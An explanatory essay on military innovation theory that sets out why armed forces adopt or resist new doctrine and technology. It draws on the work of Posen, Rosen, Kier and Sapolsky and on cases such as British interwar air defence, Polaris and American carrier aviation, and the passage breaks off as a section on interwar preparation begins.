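# Military innovation theory: why armed forces adopt or resist new technology

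## What is a military innovation, and why do armed forces resist one?

Military innovation theory is the part of security studies that explains why armed forces change how they fight, and why they often do not. The field began with *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), in which Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, compares Britain, France and Germany between the two world wars. Much of the field's evidence still comes from those twenty years, because the great powers had access to similar tanks, aircraft and radios but used them very differently. The subject also interests policymakers. Greco (2025) observes in *Tactical Innovation in the Military* that every US secretary of defense in modern history has made innovation a pillar of strategy, whether they called it transformation, reform or modernization.

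A military innovation is a large change in how a force fights, usually involving new doctrine and organisation as well as new equipment. Adaptation is a smaller adjustment of existing methods, usually made by units under the pressure of war. Doctrine is a force's agreed ideas about how it will fight, which guide its training, organisation and purchases. A service is an army, navy, air force or marine corps, and a branch is a specialised community within a service, such as armour or naval aviation.

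Adaptations often disappear when the war that prompted them ends. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces set up Human Terrain Teams to advise commanders on local society, built intelligence cells to hunt individual insurgents, bought mine-resistant vehicles and wrote a new counterinsurgency manual. According to *Putting Innovation into Practice* (Lewis, Knoll and colleagues, 2020), only the new doctrine became a lasting institutional change. But the line between adaptation and innovation is blurry, and people who write about innovation seldom say where they draw it. Lewis and colleagues reviewed 22 publications on innovation from their own research organisation, CNA, and ten neither defined the word nor described what it meant.

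### Buying a weapon and reorganising to fight with it

The Gatling gun, a hand-cranked forerunner of the machine gun, shows that an army can acquire a new weapon long before it learns how best to use it. Annis recounts the gun's history in *Military Innovation and the Tower of Babel*. Union commanders in the American Civil War privately bought twelve of the guns and used them at the siege of Petersburg in 1864–65. Because the gun sat on wheels and looked like a cannon, the troops treated it as one that fired grapeshot in sequence instead of all at once, and nobody rewrote any doctrine. The army later invested in the weapon but took decades to recognize its best use. At San Juan Hill in 1898, when the technology was more than thirty years old, three Gatling guns pinned down the Spanish defenders while American troops attacked, which is roughly how a modern army uses machine guns. They fired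 18,000 rounds in eight and a half minutes, or about 700 rounds a minute each.

A force can buy new technology and still fight exactly as before. Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999) make the same point in *Predicting Military Innovation* about poorer states that import modern arms. The hardware may add little unless command, tactics, training and support also change. Rich states can also mistake new technology for innovation. Lewis and colleagues classify most of the Pentagon's innovation offices as existing to build or fund technological solutions.

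In a 2006 survey of the field, the defence analyst Adam Grissom identified the criteria that scholars were using in practice to decide what counts as a military innovation. The change must alter how formations operate in the field, be significant in scope and impact, and make the force more effective. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, quotes Grissom's shorter definition, "a change in operational praxis that produces a significant increase in military effectiveness".

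If a change must make a force more effective to count as an innovation, no study of innovations can find that innovation does harm. The requirement also makes resistance look foolish, because every officer in the case studies who opposed an innovation opposed something that turned out well, while officers who blocked a bad idea are left out of the sample. And since effectiveness is judged by results in battle, nobody can say in peacetime whether a reform qualifies.

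Grissom was describing this habit, and other scholars have tried to avoid it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how new ways of war spread between states, deliberately leaves results out of his definition and requires only a major change in the conduct of warfare. Posen had earlier sorted doctrines into innovative and stagnant ones but, as Kuo notes, warned against assuming in advance that either was better and suggested "stability" as a less loaded word than "stagnation". Small states also sometimes innovate for reasons unrelated to operational effectiveness, according to *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin 2017), a later review of the field. Griffin bases this on Kjell Inge Bjerga and Torunn Laugen Haaland's study of Norway's joint doctrine, the doctrine its services share.

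### Why a stable doctrine is attractive

Most theories in the field start from the premise that armed forces dislike change. In *The Technology Triad*, Sickler (2021) describes existing models as assuming a general resistance that takes an outside influence to overcome. That is too sweeping, since Stephen Rosen's account relies on senior officers inside the service. Posen gives the fullest argument for the premise in his lecture notes, published by MIT OpenCourseWare as *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*. He draws it from organisation theory, the study of how large formal organisations behave.

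Large organisations exist to pursue a purpose in a regular, calculated way. Uncertainty interferes with this, so they try to reduce it wherever they can.

War is one of the most uncertain organised activities. Each side is trying to destroy the other while hiding information from it and feeding it falsehoods. Simple movements go wrong even when the enemy is barely resisting. Modern forces are also fragile, because their parts depend on one another and because they may rely heavily on a few expensive assets. The German campaign in the west broke most of the French army's strength in roughly six weeks in 1940, Japan lost four aircraft carriers in a day at Midway in 1942, and Israel destroyed Egypt's air force in a day in 1967. Most battles are less dramatic, but officers know that losses like these happen, and this influences what they do in peacetime.

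Armed forces also get very little practice at war. An army may go decades without a reliable test of its equipment or tactics. Exercises help, but a corps of two or three full divisions is so expensive to take into the field that armies almost never do it, and fully realistic training kills people. Reformers therefore usually cannot prove that the current doctrine is wrong, nor can their opponents prove that it is right.

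Under these conditions, an agreed doctrine is valuable simply because everyone has agreed on it. It lets units that cannot talk to each other guess what the others are doing. It matters most when war begins and inexperienced troops have nothing else to guide them. Posen infers from this that armed forces strongly prefer simplicity and stability.

Armed forces also resist innovation because of their members' pride and career interests. They cannot pay soldiers enough to make the risk worthwhile, so they rely on comradeship and pride, and in peacetime much of that pride attaches to the weapons of the last glorious episode. Posen's examples range from the horse to the piloted fighter aircraft. Combat officers can sell their skills only to the government, whereas doctors and lawyers who dislike an employer can find other clients, and some can change countries. Officers therefore have unusually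 strong reasons to protect their organisation's size, wealth and autonomy, and to keep its quarrels private so that outsiders cannot intervene, which makes for poorer debates about innovation.

A change should therefore be harder to carry out the more of a force's doctrine it affects. Changes that involve two services should fare especially badly. Posen's example is close air support, in which aircraft attack enemy troops near friendly ones. The army needs the help, but the air force owns the aircraft.

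The argument is a deduction, illustrated with examples, and it explains too much. Every army faces uncertainty and nearly all officers have one employer, so the argument implies that almost every force should resist change, yet some have changed a great deal in peacetime. Posen explains these cases by civilian intervention, in which political leaders act to change a service's doctrine or priorities against the service's wishes.

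Armed forces can welcome new equipment and still be reluctant to reorganise around it. Posen reports the view of Bernard Brodie, an American strategist of the early nuclear age, that improved weapons should meet no great resistance, but that militaries have trouble seeing what the weapons imply for doctrine, tactics and organisation. Posen suspects a little more resistance to the technology itself than Brodie admitted. An essay in Small Wars Journal describes new machines being fitted into existing roles, with carriers built to support battleships, tanks used to reinforce cavalry, and aircraft serving as forward observers. The US armed forces may even be too enthusiastic about new technology, since *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* documents a long American habit of expecting too much from new equipment in the short run.

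Brodie's wording also allows for an innocent explanation, that people may have a hard time seeing an implication rather than see it and fight it. The gunners at Petersburg seem to have missed the implication because their weapon looked like a cannon, not because they were defending the artillery against a rival.

### Beliefs about what soldiers do

A second account starts from culture, the beliefs that members of a force share about its purpose and their proper work. These beliefs shape which changes seem acceptable before anyone weighs the advantages and disadvantages. An army that sees its purpose as fighting large battles may treat policing villages as a distraction, even if its government often sends it to do that.

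If an armed force resists innovation because of its beliefs, those beliefs have to change before it will innovate. In work that Griffin credits with helping to bring culture into the mainstream of the field, Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff proposed three ways this can happen. Senior leaders can set out to reshape the culture. An external shock, such as a defeat, can force the change. Or a force can imitate other professional militaries and adopt their ideas of what a proper army looks like.

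Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) applies the cultural approach to the "revolution in military affairs", the combination of precision weapons, sensors and computer networks that emerged late in the Cold War. Adamsky compares Russia, the United States and Israel, and traces the differences between them to national styles of thinking. Soviet theorists described the revolution before their country could build much of the technology, while the Americans built the weapons first and worked out the theory years later. Organisation theory does not easily explain such differences, because all three forces were large bureaucracies facing an uncertain future.

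The two accounts differ in some of their predictions. Posen's reasoning implies that forces in similar positions will resist similar things, and that they will resist more when more of their doctrine is at stake. On the cultural account, two forces with the same size, weapons and threats may resist quite different reforms. The accounts also differ on a reform that would bring a service more money and independence but offend its picture of itself. A service that wants size, wealth and autonomy should accept the reform, while one that guards an identity may well refuse it. Copying a prestigious foreign model without much need for it is puzzling if a force aims to reduce uncertainty about the next war, but unsurprising if it aims to be a respectable army. Both accounts predict change after defeat, so such change doesn't help in choosing between them.

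In practice, the evidence rarely fits just one explanation. In the late 1970s General William DePuy tried to turn the US Army from counterinsurgency in Vietnam towards armoured war in Europe. He decided that changing the army was hard enough without changing the air force too, and in effect agreed privately to leave the airmen everything beyond a certain line on the battlefield. Posen would predict this. But many officers also disliked the doctrine itself, which dwelt on managing tanks and missiles to destroy the most enemy vehicles and gave little space to manoeuvre or counter-attack. Some fully agreed that the army had to reform but found this reform alien to their understanding of war, which looks much more like cultural resistance. Posen's own argument also includes some culture, since attachment to the horse or the fighter aircraft is as much a shared belief about soldiering as a career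 interest.

### The case for resisting

So far resistance has appeared mostly as an obstacle. There is a serious case that it is often sensible.

Peacetime reformers have to prepare for a war that nobody has seen. The historians Allan Millett and Williamson Murray warn that "wrong choices and irrelevant investments will occur and will be hard to correct" (quoted in Kuo 2022). A new method is unproven, and adopting it usually means running down an old one that has worked. Kuo's dissertation, on innovations that go wrong, argues that the capabilities a force loses may matter as much as those it gains. If the new doctrine fails in the first battle, the force may not get a chance to fix it.

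The case against changing doctrine is stronger just before a war. Even if someone could show a few weeks beforehand that the current doctrine was not quite right, Posen doubts that the commander should change it: "An agreed poor doctrine may be preferable to none at all". Troops who have half learned a better method may do worse than troops who share a mediocre one, because units most need to predict each other's actions in the first days of fighting. Posen lists forces that handled the transition from peace to war badly, among them the Americans at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in 1943 and the first US divisions to reach Korea in 1950.

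This argument justifies waiting only when war is near. It does little to defend an army that refuses to run experiments during fifteen years of peace. But a force seldom knows which situation it is in, and a general who every year expects war the next will always have a respectable reason to wait.

### Four schools and a complaint

Grissom's survey sorted explanations of innovation into four schools, and the labels have stuck.

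- The civil-military school, which Posen founded, credits political leaders working with unorthodox officers.
- The interservice school looks to competition between services for missions, money and prestige.
- The intraservice school, which builds on Rosen's work, looks to contests between the branches of a single service.
- The cultural school holds that shared beliefs determine which changes a force will consider and how they take shape.

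Grissom complained that all four deal mainly with change from the top, where ministers or generals decide and units in the field carry it out. Many changes have instead begun in the field. The German 88-millimetre gun was originally an anti-aircraft weapon, but German crews in the Spanish Civil War turned it on tanks. The German Army reviewed the gun in 1937 and dismissed it for that purpose, yet it became one of the most feared anti-tank guns of the Second World War.

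Research on change from below grew quickly after 2006, partly because Western forces gave scholars access during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Innovation in the United States Air Force*, Grissom, Lee and Mueller (2016) found that new kinds of air campaign tended to come from individuals and operational units, whereas most military innovation came through formal changes to doctrine and organisation. However, Sergio Catignani's research on the British army in Afghanistan, which Griffin reviews, suggests that when units improvise well, their service can feel less pressure to learn lasting lessons.

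## Do civilian leaders or rival services force armed forces to change?

Even if armed forces prefer a settled doctrine, some have changed theirs. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen looks for the cause outside the service, in foreign threats and the politicians who respond to them. The book classifies doctrines by whether they are offensive, defensive or deterrent, how well they fit the state's political aims, and how innovative they are. Posen then asks which of two theories better predicts the doctrines of France, Britain and Germany between the wars.

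Organisation theory predicts that military doctrine will be offensive, stagnant and badly matched to policy. Officers like the offensive because the attacker can carry out its own plan and disrupt the enemy's. The mismatch with policy comes partly from secrecy, which begins as a way to deceive enemies and becomes a way to keep politicians out. Posen gives two examples in the lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. The US Strategic Air Command worked hard to hide its nuclear war plan from Pentagon officials. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, may not have known that the army's plan required a surprise attack before Germany had finished mobilising, which left less time for diplomacy than he thought.

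In balance-of-power theory, states have no higher authority to protect them, so they watch each other's strength and respond when a rival grows stronger. Posen applies this to military doctrine. He argues that politicians leave soldiers alone while danger is low, but examine the war plans as it rises and intervene if they dislike what they find. Few politicians know enough to design a doctrine, so they rely on the expertise of mavericks, officers with unorthodox ideas. Both theories expect little innovation in quiet times. They disagree about what happens when a threat grows, so the 1930s are a better test of them than quieter periods.

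In Posen's account, Hitler wanted quick victories over isolated enemies and backed Heinz Guderian's armoured divisions against more cautious generals. In Britain, ministers who feared bombing made the air force build a fighter defence. France could not expect to beat Germany without British help, so a defensive doctrine that gave allies time to act made sense. But French politicians seldom asked how the army meant to fight, and its methods stagnated, as organisation theory would predict. Posen concludes that balance-of-power theory is more useful than organisation theory. He compares only three countries, so his conclusion depends heavily on whether his account of Britain is right.

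### British air defence

Posen holds that the Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted bombers but that the government imposed a defensive strategy, starting work on radar in 1934 and giving fighters priority from 1937. The maverick in his account is Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command from 1936 to 1940. Stephen Rosen, whose theory credits innovation to senior officers within a service, replies that the RAF's leaders had supported air defence since 1923. Alexander's *‘Despised and Neglected’?* goes through the decisions in order, some of which support Posen and others Rosen.

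Politicians began the organisation of London's air defence. On 13 June 1917 German bombers raided London in daylight and killed 162 people. On 11 July the War Cabinet appointed a committee made up of the prime minister and the South African general Jan Smuts, and within eight days they had recommended a single commander for fighters and ground defences. Major General Edward Ashmore, an artillery officer who could also fly, held the post by the end of July. He placed a belt of guns east of London with a fighter zone behind it, and improved the telephone lines that carried observers' reports to an operations centre.

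After the war the government dismantled most of this. The last home fighter squadron disbanded in January 1920, as Jordan recounts in *The Air Defence of Great Britain*. Then relations with France worsened, and ministers noticed how many French bombers could reach London. Lloyd George's government decided on a home defence force of 23 squadrons in August 1922, and its successor raised the figure to 52 in June 1923.

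Officers from the RAF and the army worked out how to use the fighters. The aircraft would wait on the ground, because standing patrols needed far more of them. Under the 52-squadron scheme the main fighting zone began 35 miles inland, because the bombers would fly that far while the defenders took off and climbed to meet them at 14,000 feet. Only earlier warning or a faster response could move the zone towards the coast. From 1923 a committee under Major General Cecil Romer gave the system its chain of command and a network of observer posts with direct lines to headquarters.

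The RAF's chief, Hugh Trenchard, preferred bombers. At meetings in July 1923 he proposed 39 bomber squadrons and 13 fighter squadrons. Four air vice-marshals asked for between 14 and 20 fighter squadrons, and Trenchard settled on 17. Jordan treats this as a case of senior officers outvoting their chief, and Cox, in *Churchill and His Airmen*, agrees that many besides Dowding wanted air defence. The episode is good evidence that the service was not united behind the bomber. But Trenchard gave up only four squadrons, and two-thirds of the planned force were still bombers.

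The RAF also held air defence exercises. The defenders intercepted half the raids in 1927, and in 1931 they intercepted 83 per cent of daylight raids on London and 46 per cent of night raids. Stanley Baldwin nonetheless told the public in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Alexander calls this disingenuous and notes that Baldwin wanted to energise disarmament talks.

By 1934 Germany had replaced France as the danger, and ministers overruled the air force. Edward Ellington, chief of the air staff, refused to add fighters at the expense of bombers until all 52 squadrons existed, and thought the 17 planned fighter squadrons were enough. Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded the Cabinet to rewrite the rearmament programme. The new version halved the army's share, cut the navy's by 60 per cent and almost doubled the RAF's. It called for 75 home squadrons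 by 1940, including 41 bomber and 28 fighter squadrons. Chamberlain wanted a force large enough to deter an enemy, so the plan expanded both bombers and fighters more than it shifted the RAF towards fighters.

Radar fits Posen's account less well. The RAF already knew that it lacked early warning, and had tried concrete sound mirrors, which picked up approaching aircraft at unpredictable distances. In October 1934 A. P. Rowe, an official in the Air Ministry's research directorate, went through its files and recommended a scientific committee on air defence. Its future chairman, Henry Tizard, visited the RAF's home defence headquarters the same month to discuss electrical methods of detection. The committee first met on 28 January 1935 and considered Robert Watson-Watt's proposal for detection by radio on 21 February. A demonstration succeeded five days later. Most of these people were civilians,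 but they were scientists and officials working with the air force, and the Cabinet did not have to force radar on it. Radar became useful quickly because the RAF already had operations rooms and telephone lines for passing on the new information.

Ministers intervened again over production. By 1937 Chamberlain, now prime minister, doubted that Britain could afford to match the German air force. Late that year Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, put fighters first and postponed the heavy bombers. But he was choosing between aircraft that the RAF had already asked for. It had issued its requirement for the eight-gun Hurricane and Spitfire in 1935. Gray (2012), in *Clipping the Eagle’s Wings*, dates the first squadron deliveries of the Hurricane to November 1937 and of the Spitfire to August 1938. With fighters given priority, factories built 1,367 Hurricanes and 724 Spitfires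 between June and October 1940, comfortably more than the RAF lost.

RAF officers were responsible for most of the design. They kept Ashmore's system alive, worked out the distances, ran the exercises and identified what they lacked. Ministers determined the scale and much of the timing. They created the home force in 1922–23, slowed its growth after the Locarno treaties of 1925 eased tension in Europe, and expanded it when Germany rearmed, roughly as balance-of-power theory predicts. Ellington was content with 17 fighter squadrons in 1934, but in the summer of 1940 Fighter Command had 48 squadrons of Hurricanes and Spitfires.

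Posen's weakest claim is that Dowding was a maverick. Dowding had been the air force's head of supply and research since 1930, a post an outsider would be unlikely to hold, and several parts of the system were older than his command. Gray still gives Dowding a large share of the credit, alongside 25 years of work on home defence, but he could deserve it without having been a rebel.

Much of the case for the RAF comes from Alexander, Jordan and Cox, who published in the RAF's own journal, although all three follow or agree with the academic historian John Ferris. A 2022 book by Adrian Phillips, which Powell reviews in *Rearming the RAF for the Second World War*, continues the dispute by attacking the more favourable view of British air rearmament. Civilian intervention can also fit a doctrine to the government's policy without making the policy a good one. Alexander points out that the ministers'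 choices left the army short of resources when it might have helped to save France, and without the fall of France there would have been no Battle of Britain.

### France and the post-war United States

The political scientist Elizabeth Kier, in *Imagining War* (1997), disputes Posen's account of France. She argues that French politicians did intervene, but were more concerned with their domestic rivals than with Germany. The left feared that a professional army would side with the right against the republic, and preferred short-service conscripts. In 1928 parliament cut service to one year. French officers believed that men with so little training could only defend, or advance in small, tightly controlled steps, so they saw a defensive doctrine as the only possible one.

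The law did not strictly require that conclusion. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle proposed adding a professional armoured force, and most senior officers disliked the idea about as much as the left did. Kier attributes the doctrine to a political bargain combined with a belief about conscripts, and without that belief the bargain might have produced a different doctrine.

This accounts for how little French doctrine changed as Germany rearmed, which Posen's theory explains poorly. It also counts against the claim that armies generally favour the offensive. But France went back to two years' service in 1935 and kept its doctrine, so either the belief outlived the conditions behind it or something else, perhaps inertia, also kept the doctrine in place. A defensive doctrine was also reasonable under Posen's theory, because France needed British help in any case.

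*Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (Gallo, 2018) poses a broader challenge. It compares the US Army and Marine Corps from 1945 to 2001. The army changed its doctrine five times in those years, only once during a war. Three of the changes redefined how it would fight a conventional enemy. The other two, on counterinsurgency and on the wider range of missions after the Cold War, changed principles more than practice.

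Gallo finds that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for innovation. The army could rewrite its doctrine without politicians forcing it to, and political pressure could fail, as it did when President Kennedy pressed a reluctant army to take counterinsurgency seriously. Gallo agrees with Posen that foreign threats best explain why doctrine changed, but finds that officers could respond to them on their own.

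The result is strong evidence that peacetime innovation does not always need a politician behind it. It is weaker evidence about how much politicians matter, partly because Gallo studies official doctrine, and an army with a permanent staff for writing manuals may revise them more readily than it changes its equipment and career paths. Civilian intervention is also hard to identify. *Civilian Control of the Military* points out that few disputes clearly set civilians against officers, since both groups are often divided. The British decisions of 1934 show the difficulty, because Treasury and Foreign Office officials wanted more squadrons while the service chiefs, including the air force's own, resisted.

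Posen's best reply is that politicians can change a service without giving it an order. According to the Niskanen Center, a later essay by Posen lists possible intervention by civilian officials among the uncertainties that armed forces use doctrine to manage. A general who expects ministers to interfere may reform first to keep them out, leaving no ministerial order for historians to find. This is plausible and fits the view that services prize their autonomy, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both the presence and the absence of intervention now count in its favour. Testing it would require evidence that the officers were worried about ministers interfering when they made the change.

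Posen doesn't assume politicians are right. In May and June 1940, Churchill kept asking Dowding for more fighter squadrons to send to France, although Dowding had explained that too few would remain to defend Britain. Dowding resisted, and according to Posen, Churchill never forgave him.

### Competition between services

Interservice rivalry can also push armed forces to change. A service that fears losing a mission, and the money and prestige that go with it, has a reason to take risks it would normally avoid. Huntington's *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services* (1961) questioned the common view that such rivalry was simply wasteful. Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at MIT, went further and argued for more of it. *Let 'Em Fight*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the case, adds that rivalry helps civilians control the military. The air force may reveal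 weaknesses that the navy would hide, and a minister in a dispute with generals and admirals is in a stronger position if some of them support him.

Sapolsky's main example is Polaris, the US Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. From 1953 the Eisenhower administration relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter the Soviet Union, which favoured the air force, with its long-range bombers. The navy had a nuclear cruise missile with a range of under 500 miles. Its technical bureaus thought ballistic missiles too dangerous to operate from ships, and many officers objected to a weapon meant to strike cities. In 1955 a new chief of naval operations, Arleigh Burke, bypassed the bureaus by creating a Special Projects Office that reported directly to him.

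Watson recounts in *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department* that the government gave Polaris the highest national priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The program also received funding. The first Polaris submarine entered service on 30 December 1959 (Naval Gazing, 2021), a little under two years after the navy ordered it.

Polaris mattered to doctrine because American leaders worried that a Soviet strike could destroy bombers and missiles on land. A submarine hidden at sea could survive the strike and retaliate. Cote (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, finds that competition from the navy also led to better protection for the land-based forces. Cote compares Polaris with Trident II, a later navy missile. By then the navy and air force were cooperating, the navy presented Trident II as a complement to the air force's missiles, and those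 missiles became no safer. Civilian leaders had worried about vulnerability in both periods, so Cote concludes that relations between the services explain the different outcomes.

The comparison is well chosen, but it rests on two weapons from different decades, and Cote describes the Trident evidence as somewhat weaker. Civilians were also deeply involved in Polaris. In 1955 a government panel had recommended medium-range missiles and suggested looking at ships as well as land bases. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Missiles, Ballistic and Cruise* (2005) trace American ballistic missiles to both civilian pressure and service rivalry. Civilian officials insisted on having the missiles soon and wanted the air force in charge, and the other services offered alternatives because they feared for their future. Burke's struggle with the bureaus adds a third cause, since rivalry gave the navy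 a motive but did not settle the argument inside it.

The US Army felt the same pressure in the same decade and did much worse. Andrew Bacevich describes this in *The Pentomic Era* (1986), which Griffin says is often treated as the origin of the interservice school. Eisenhower's strategy left little room for large ground forces, and the army shrank by more than a third between 1953 and 1958. Its leaders needed to show that it had a role in a nuclear war.

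Army leaders responded with the Pentomic division, which had five smaller "battle groups" in place of three regiments. The groups were spread out so that a single nuclear weapon could not destroy them all, and in theory they could gather quickly for an attack. The army also gave the division its own nuclear rockets. But commanders struggled to control five scattered groups at once, the troops lacked the armoured vehicles they needed to disperse and regroup, and the division was too weak for a long conventional fight. The army began to replace the design in 1961.

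Rivalry explains why both services changed, but not why only the navy's change worked. A service competing for money needs a proposal that the people who fund it will accept, whether or not it would win a war. The navy's proposal happened to solve a problem that worried the whole government, and engineers could test most of it by firing missiles, whereas nobody could test an atomic land battle. Researchers who count a change as an innovation only if it makes a force more effective would exclude the army's Pentomic division, making rivalry look like a more reliable cause of improvement than it is.

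Competing services may also give bad advice. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, expects an army to recommend artillery and infantry against a target even when a cruise missile would be cheaper. That weakens Sapolsky's point about information. A minister may learn the faults of each service's plan from its rivals, but no service may recommend the best option if it would bring none of them any money.

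### Changes that need two services

Polaris belonged entirely to the navy, which supplied the submarine, the missile and the crew. Posen expects changes that need two services to fare much worse. Besides close air support, the lecture notes list German air support for the German navy and the long-range American army aircraft that hunted submarines in the Atlantic. AirLand Battle, the US Army's doctrine of the 1980s, called for attacks on Soviet reserves far behind the front, which was largely a job for aircraft. Posen judges that the air half of the doctrine was still underdeveloped in the 1991 Gulf War. The army tried to build long-range rockets to do the work itself.

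Interwar Britain offers some support. In a book reviewed by Smith (2025), Neil Datson argues that creating the RAF in 1918 damaged the army and navy by taking away air arms that each had built for its own needs. According to From Balloons to Drones, a website on air power, the RAF saw the value of close air support but focused elsewhere, remembering the heavy losses of the First World War, while Germany developed liaison officers, recognition signals and radio channels for the task. Yet the German air force was also a separate service, so separation does not necessarily prevent cooperation, though it was probably easier in Germany because many of the air force's early leaders had come from the army.

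British air defence also crossed a boundary between services, and it worked. The army owned the guns and searchlights, the RAF owned the fighters, and after 1923 one air force commander directed them all. Politicians had settled the question of command in 1917, when London was under attack and the RAF had not yet been formed, so it could not contest the decision.

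## How does a service change from within?

Politicians can order a service to change, but they rarely choose which of its officers reach high command. Stephen Rosen built a theory on this, first in a 1988 article in the journal *International Security* and then in *Winning the Next War* (1991). An unorthodox officer with political friends may win an argument, but the new method will fade if the officers who practise it never reach senior rank.

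In Rosen's account, peacetime innovation starts when respected senior officers see a lasting change in their service's situation. They form a theory of victory, an explanation of what the next war will look like and how to win it, and turn it into new tasks that units can practise. Then they open a promotion pathway so that officers who practise the new way of fighting can reach senior rank. A young officer who joins a new branch needs twenty years or more to become an admiral or general, so a major innovation takes about a generation.

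The US Marine Corps went through these steps between the wars. Its officers expected a war with Japan in which the fleet would need island bases, some of them held by Japan. The corps therefore had to learn to land troops against defenders, which most armed forces thought impossible after the British failure at Gallipoli in 1915. Murray (2002) reports in *Two Lectures* that the marines' schools raised the share of teaching on amphibious operations from 25 to 60 per cent between the mid-1920s and the 1930s. Rosen credits General John Russell with making amphibious work a route to promotion through a new Fleet Marine Force.

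The theory is harder to apply before the result is known. In retrospect, an officer will look respected or like a crank depending on whether the reform succeeded. Promotions are easier to check, because service records show who rose and when.

### American aircraft carriers

American carrier aviation fits Rosen's theory better than any other case. It began with war games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Admiral William Sims, who had commanded US naval forces in European waters during the First World War, became the college's president and redesigned the games to give officers practice in making decisions. Players commanded miniature fleets and could use aircraft almost as they liked, as long as the aircraft did only what experienced aviators said they could do.

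In a war game at the end of 1923, the American side had five carriers and its opponent four, although the real U.S. Navy did not yet have one ready for operations. The American players launched 200 aircraft and damaged the enemy's carriers and one of its battleships.

The games showed that carrier aircraft strike in pulses, whereas battleships fire in a more or less steady stream and can shift their fire to the enemy ships still afloat. A carrier's aircraft attack together, then have to return, refuel and rearm before they can attack again. The damage from one pulse rises roughly in proportion to the number of aircraft in it. Striking first also matters a great deal, because a carrier with a wrecked deck cannot launch aircraft. The players concluded that the enemy's carriers should be the first target.

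Joseph Reeves took the Naval War College's course for senior officers in 1923 and then ran its tactics department. In 1925 he went to sea with the US Navy's first carrier, USS Langley, and worked to increase the number of aircraft it could launch at once. His crew improved the cables that stopped landing aircraft. They also invented a crash barrier to protect aircraft parked further along the deck, so they no longer had to clear the deck before each landing. They practised refuelling and rearming until they could do both much faster. Within a year Reeves raised the number of aircraft that Langley could operate in simulated combat from 14 to 48.

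The navy then tried carriers in its annual exercises. In early 1929 the carrier Saratoga left the attacking battle fleet and launched a mock strike on the Panama Canal that surprised the defenders. Afterwards the commander of Saratoga's force predicted that the navy would come to accept Reeves's plan for a powerful, mobile force with the carrier as its "nucleus". Umpires often came from the Newport faculty and took the results back to the next round of games. According to *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011), hypotheses from the college's work also often framed the exercises.

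Even so, most naval officers still expected the battleship to dominate, and the navy formed its fast carrier task forces only in 1943, two decades after the early war games. That is close to the generation Rosen describes, although the war clearly sped up the last stage. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* describes the process as institutional learning that wartime competition accelerated and tested.

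### Moffett and the law of 1926

Young officers would not stay in aviation if flying ended their careers. Admiral William Moffett, who ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933, did the most to protect those careers. The bureau drew up the aviation budget, set the requirements for new aircraft, and controlled the training and, to some degree, the promotion of aviators. An aviator's prospects therefore depended less on officers who had served mainly in battleships.

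Moffett also had outside help. A government panel on aviation policy, the Morrow Board, recommended that only aviators command carriers, and Congress made this law in 1926. The rule reserved some of the navy's most important commands for the new branch. It also shortened the wait for senior aviators, because established officers went to flight school to qualify. One of them was William Halsey, who later led carrier forces against Japan.

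The law appears to support Posen. Rosen argues that civilians can do little in peacetime because they do not control promotions, but here Congress decided who could hold a command that led to promotion. Moffett had the support of leading Republican politicians before he took over the bureau, and Murray credits Moffett's connections in Congress with keeping him there when more senior officers tried to remove him.

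But the timing does not fit Posen's theory that politicians intervene as foreign danger rises. In 1926 there was no urgent threat, and the games and the first experiments on Langley had already taken place. Moffett was also not a maverick like Billy Mitchell, an army officer who campaigned for a separate air force. Rosen argues that such outsiders often harden resistance. Rivalry between services also gave the navy a reason to treat its aviators well, since Hone and colleagues call Moffett's bureau the key obstacle to putting all military aviation under one department.

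*Winning the Next War* accepts that civilians can speed up changes that officers have already begun. That describes 1926 fairly, but it may understate the importance of that year's law. A branch with good ideas can still lose its best people, and nobody can know whether Moffett would have kept his without Congress. The case suggests that politicians can change careers within a service when an insider tells them which rule to change.

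Rosen contrasts the American carriers with two failures. The Royal Navy had ideas about carrier aviation but no secure career route for aviators, and the US Army never made counterinsurgency work good for an officer's career, which helps explain why Kennedy's pressure failed. The British case doesn't isolate the effect of careers, because politicians had moved the navy's air arm into the RAF in 1918. Careers explain part of the difference between the two navies, but politicians helped shape those careers in both.

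### Learning during a war

Rosen treats wartime innovation separately because combat replaces guesswork with evidence only on questions that a force already knows to ask. A force whose bombs miss can see the problem and train its crews better, which Rosen calls reform. But a new way of fighting may require a new measure of success, which the force has to work out while it is fighting.

The British army had tanks from 1916 but was slow to recognise their value. Rosen argues that this value became clear only when commanders thought of the war as a contest of manpower and asked how many men were lost in an attack. Tanks compared well by that measure at Cambrai in 1917. Poor intelligence about German casualties had made such comparisons difficult.

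American submariners had trained to approach warships stealthily in support of the battle fleet, but after 1941 their most valuable targets turned out to be Japanese merchant ships. The navy replaced cautious captains with younger ones, who sank far more than their share of ships. Tactics changed quickly, but the navy was slow to recognize how much the sinkings were hurting Japan's war economy.

Rosen concludes from these cases, and from the bombing of Germany, that wartime innovation usually comes late and affects the outcome less than people expect. But all of this evidence comes from the two world wars, and the rapid spread of drones in Ukraine challenges his conclusion. Speed may not give either side a lasting lead, however. According to The Signal (2025), Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues that armed forces copy and counter new technology so fast that the benefit of having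 it first soon disappears.

### The same problem in different countries

If wartime lessons come late, the quality of peacetime preparation matters more. Williamson Murray and Allan Millett studied this preparation in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), a collection of essays on the seven major military powers. Their motive was practical, because they expected Western forces after the Cold War to have less money and a vaguer idea of their opponents (Murray and Millett 1996, chapter *Innovation*).

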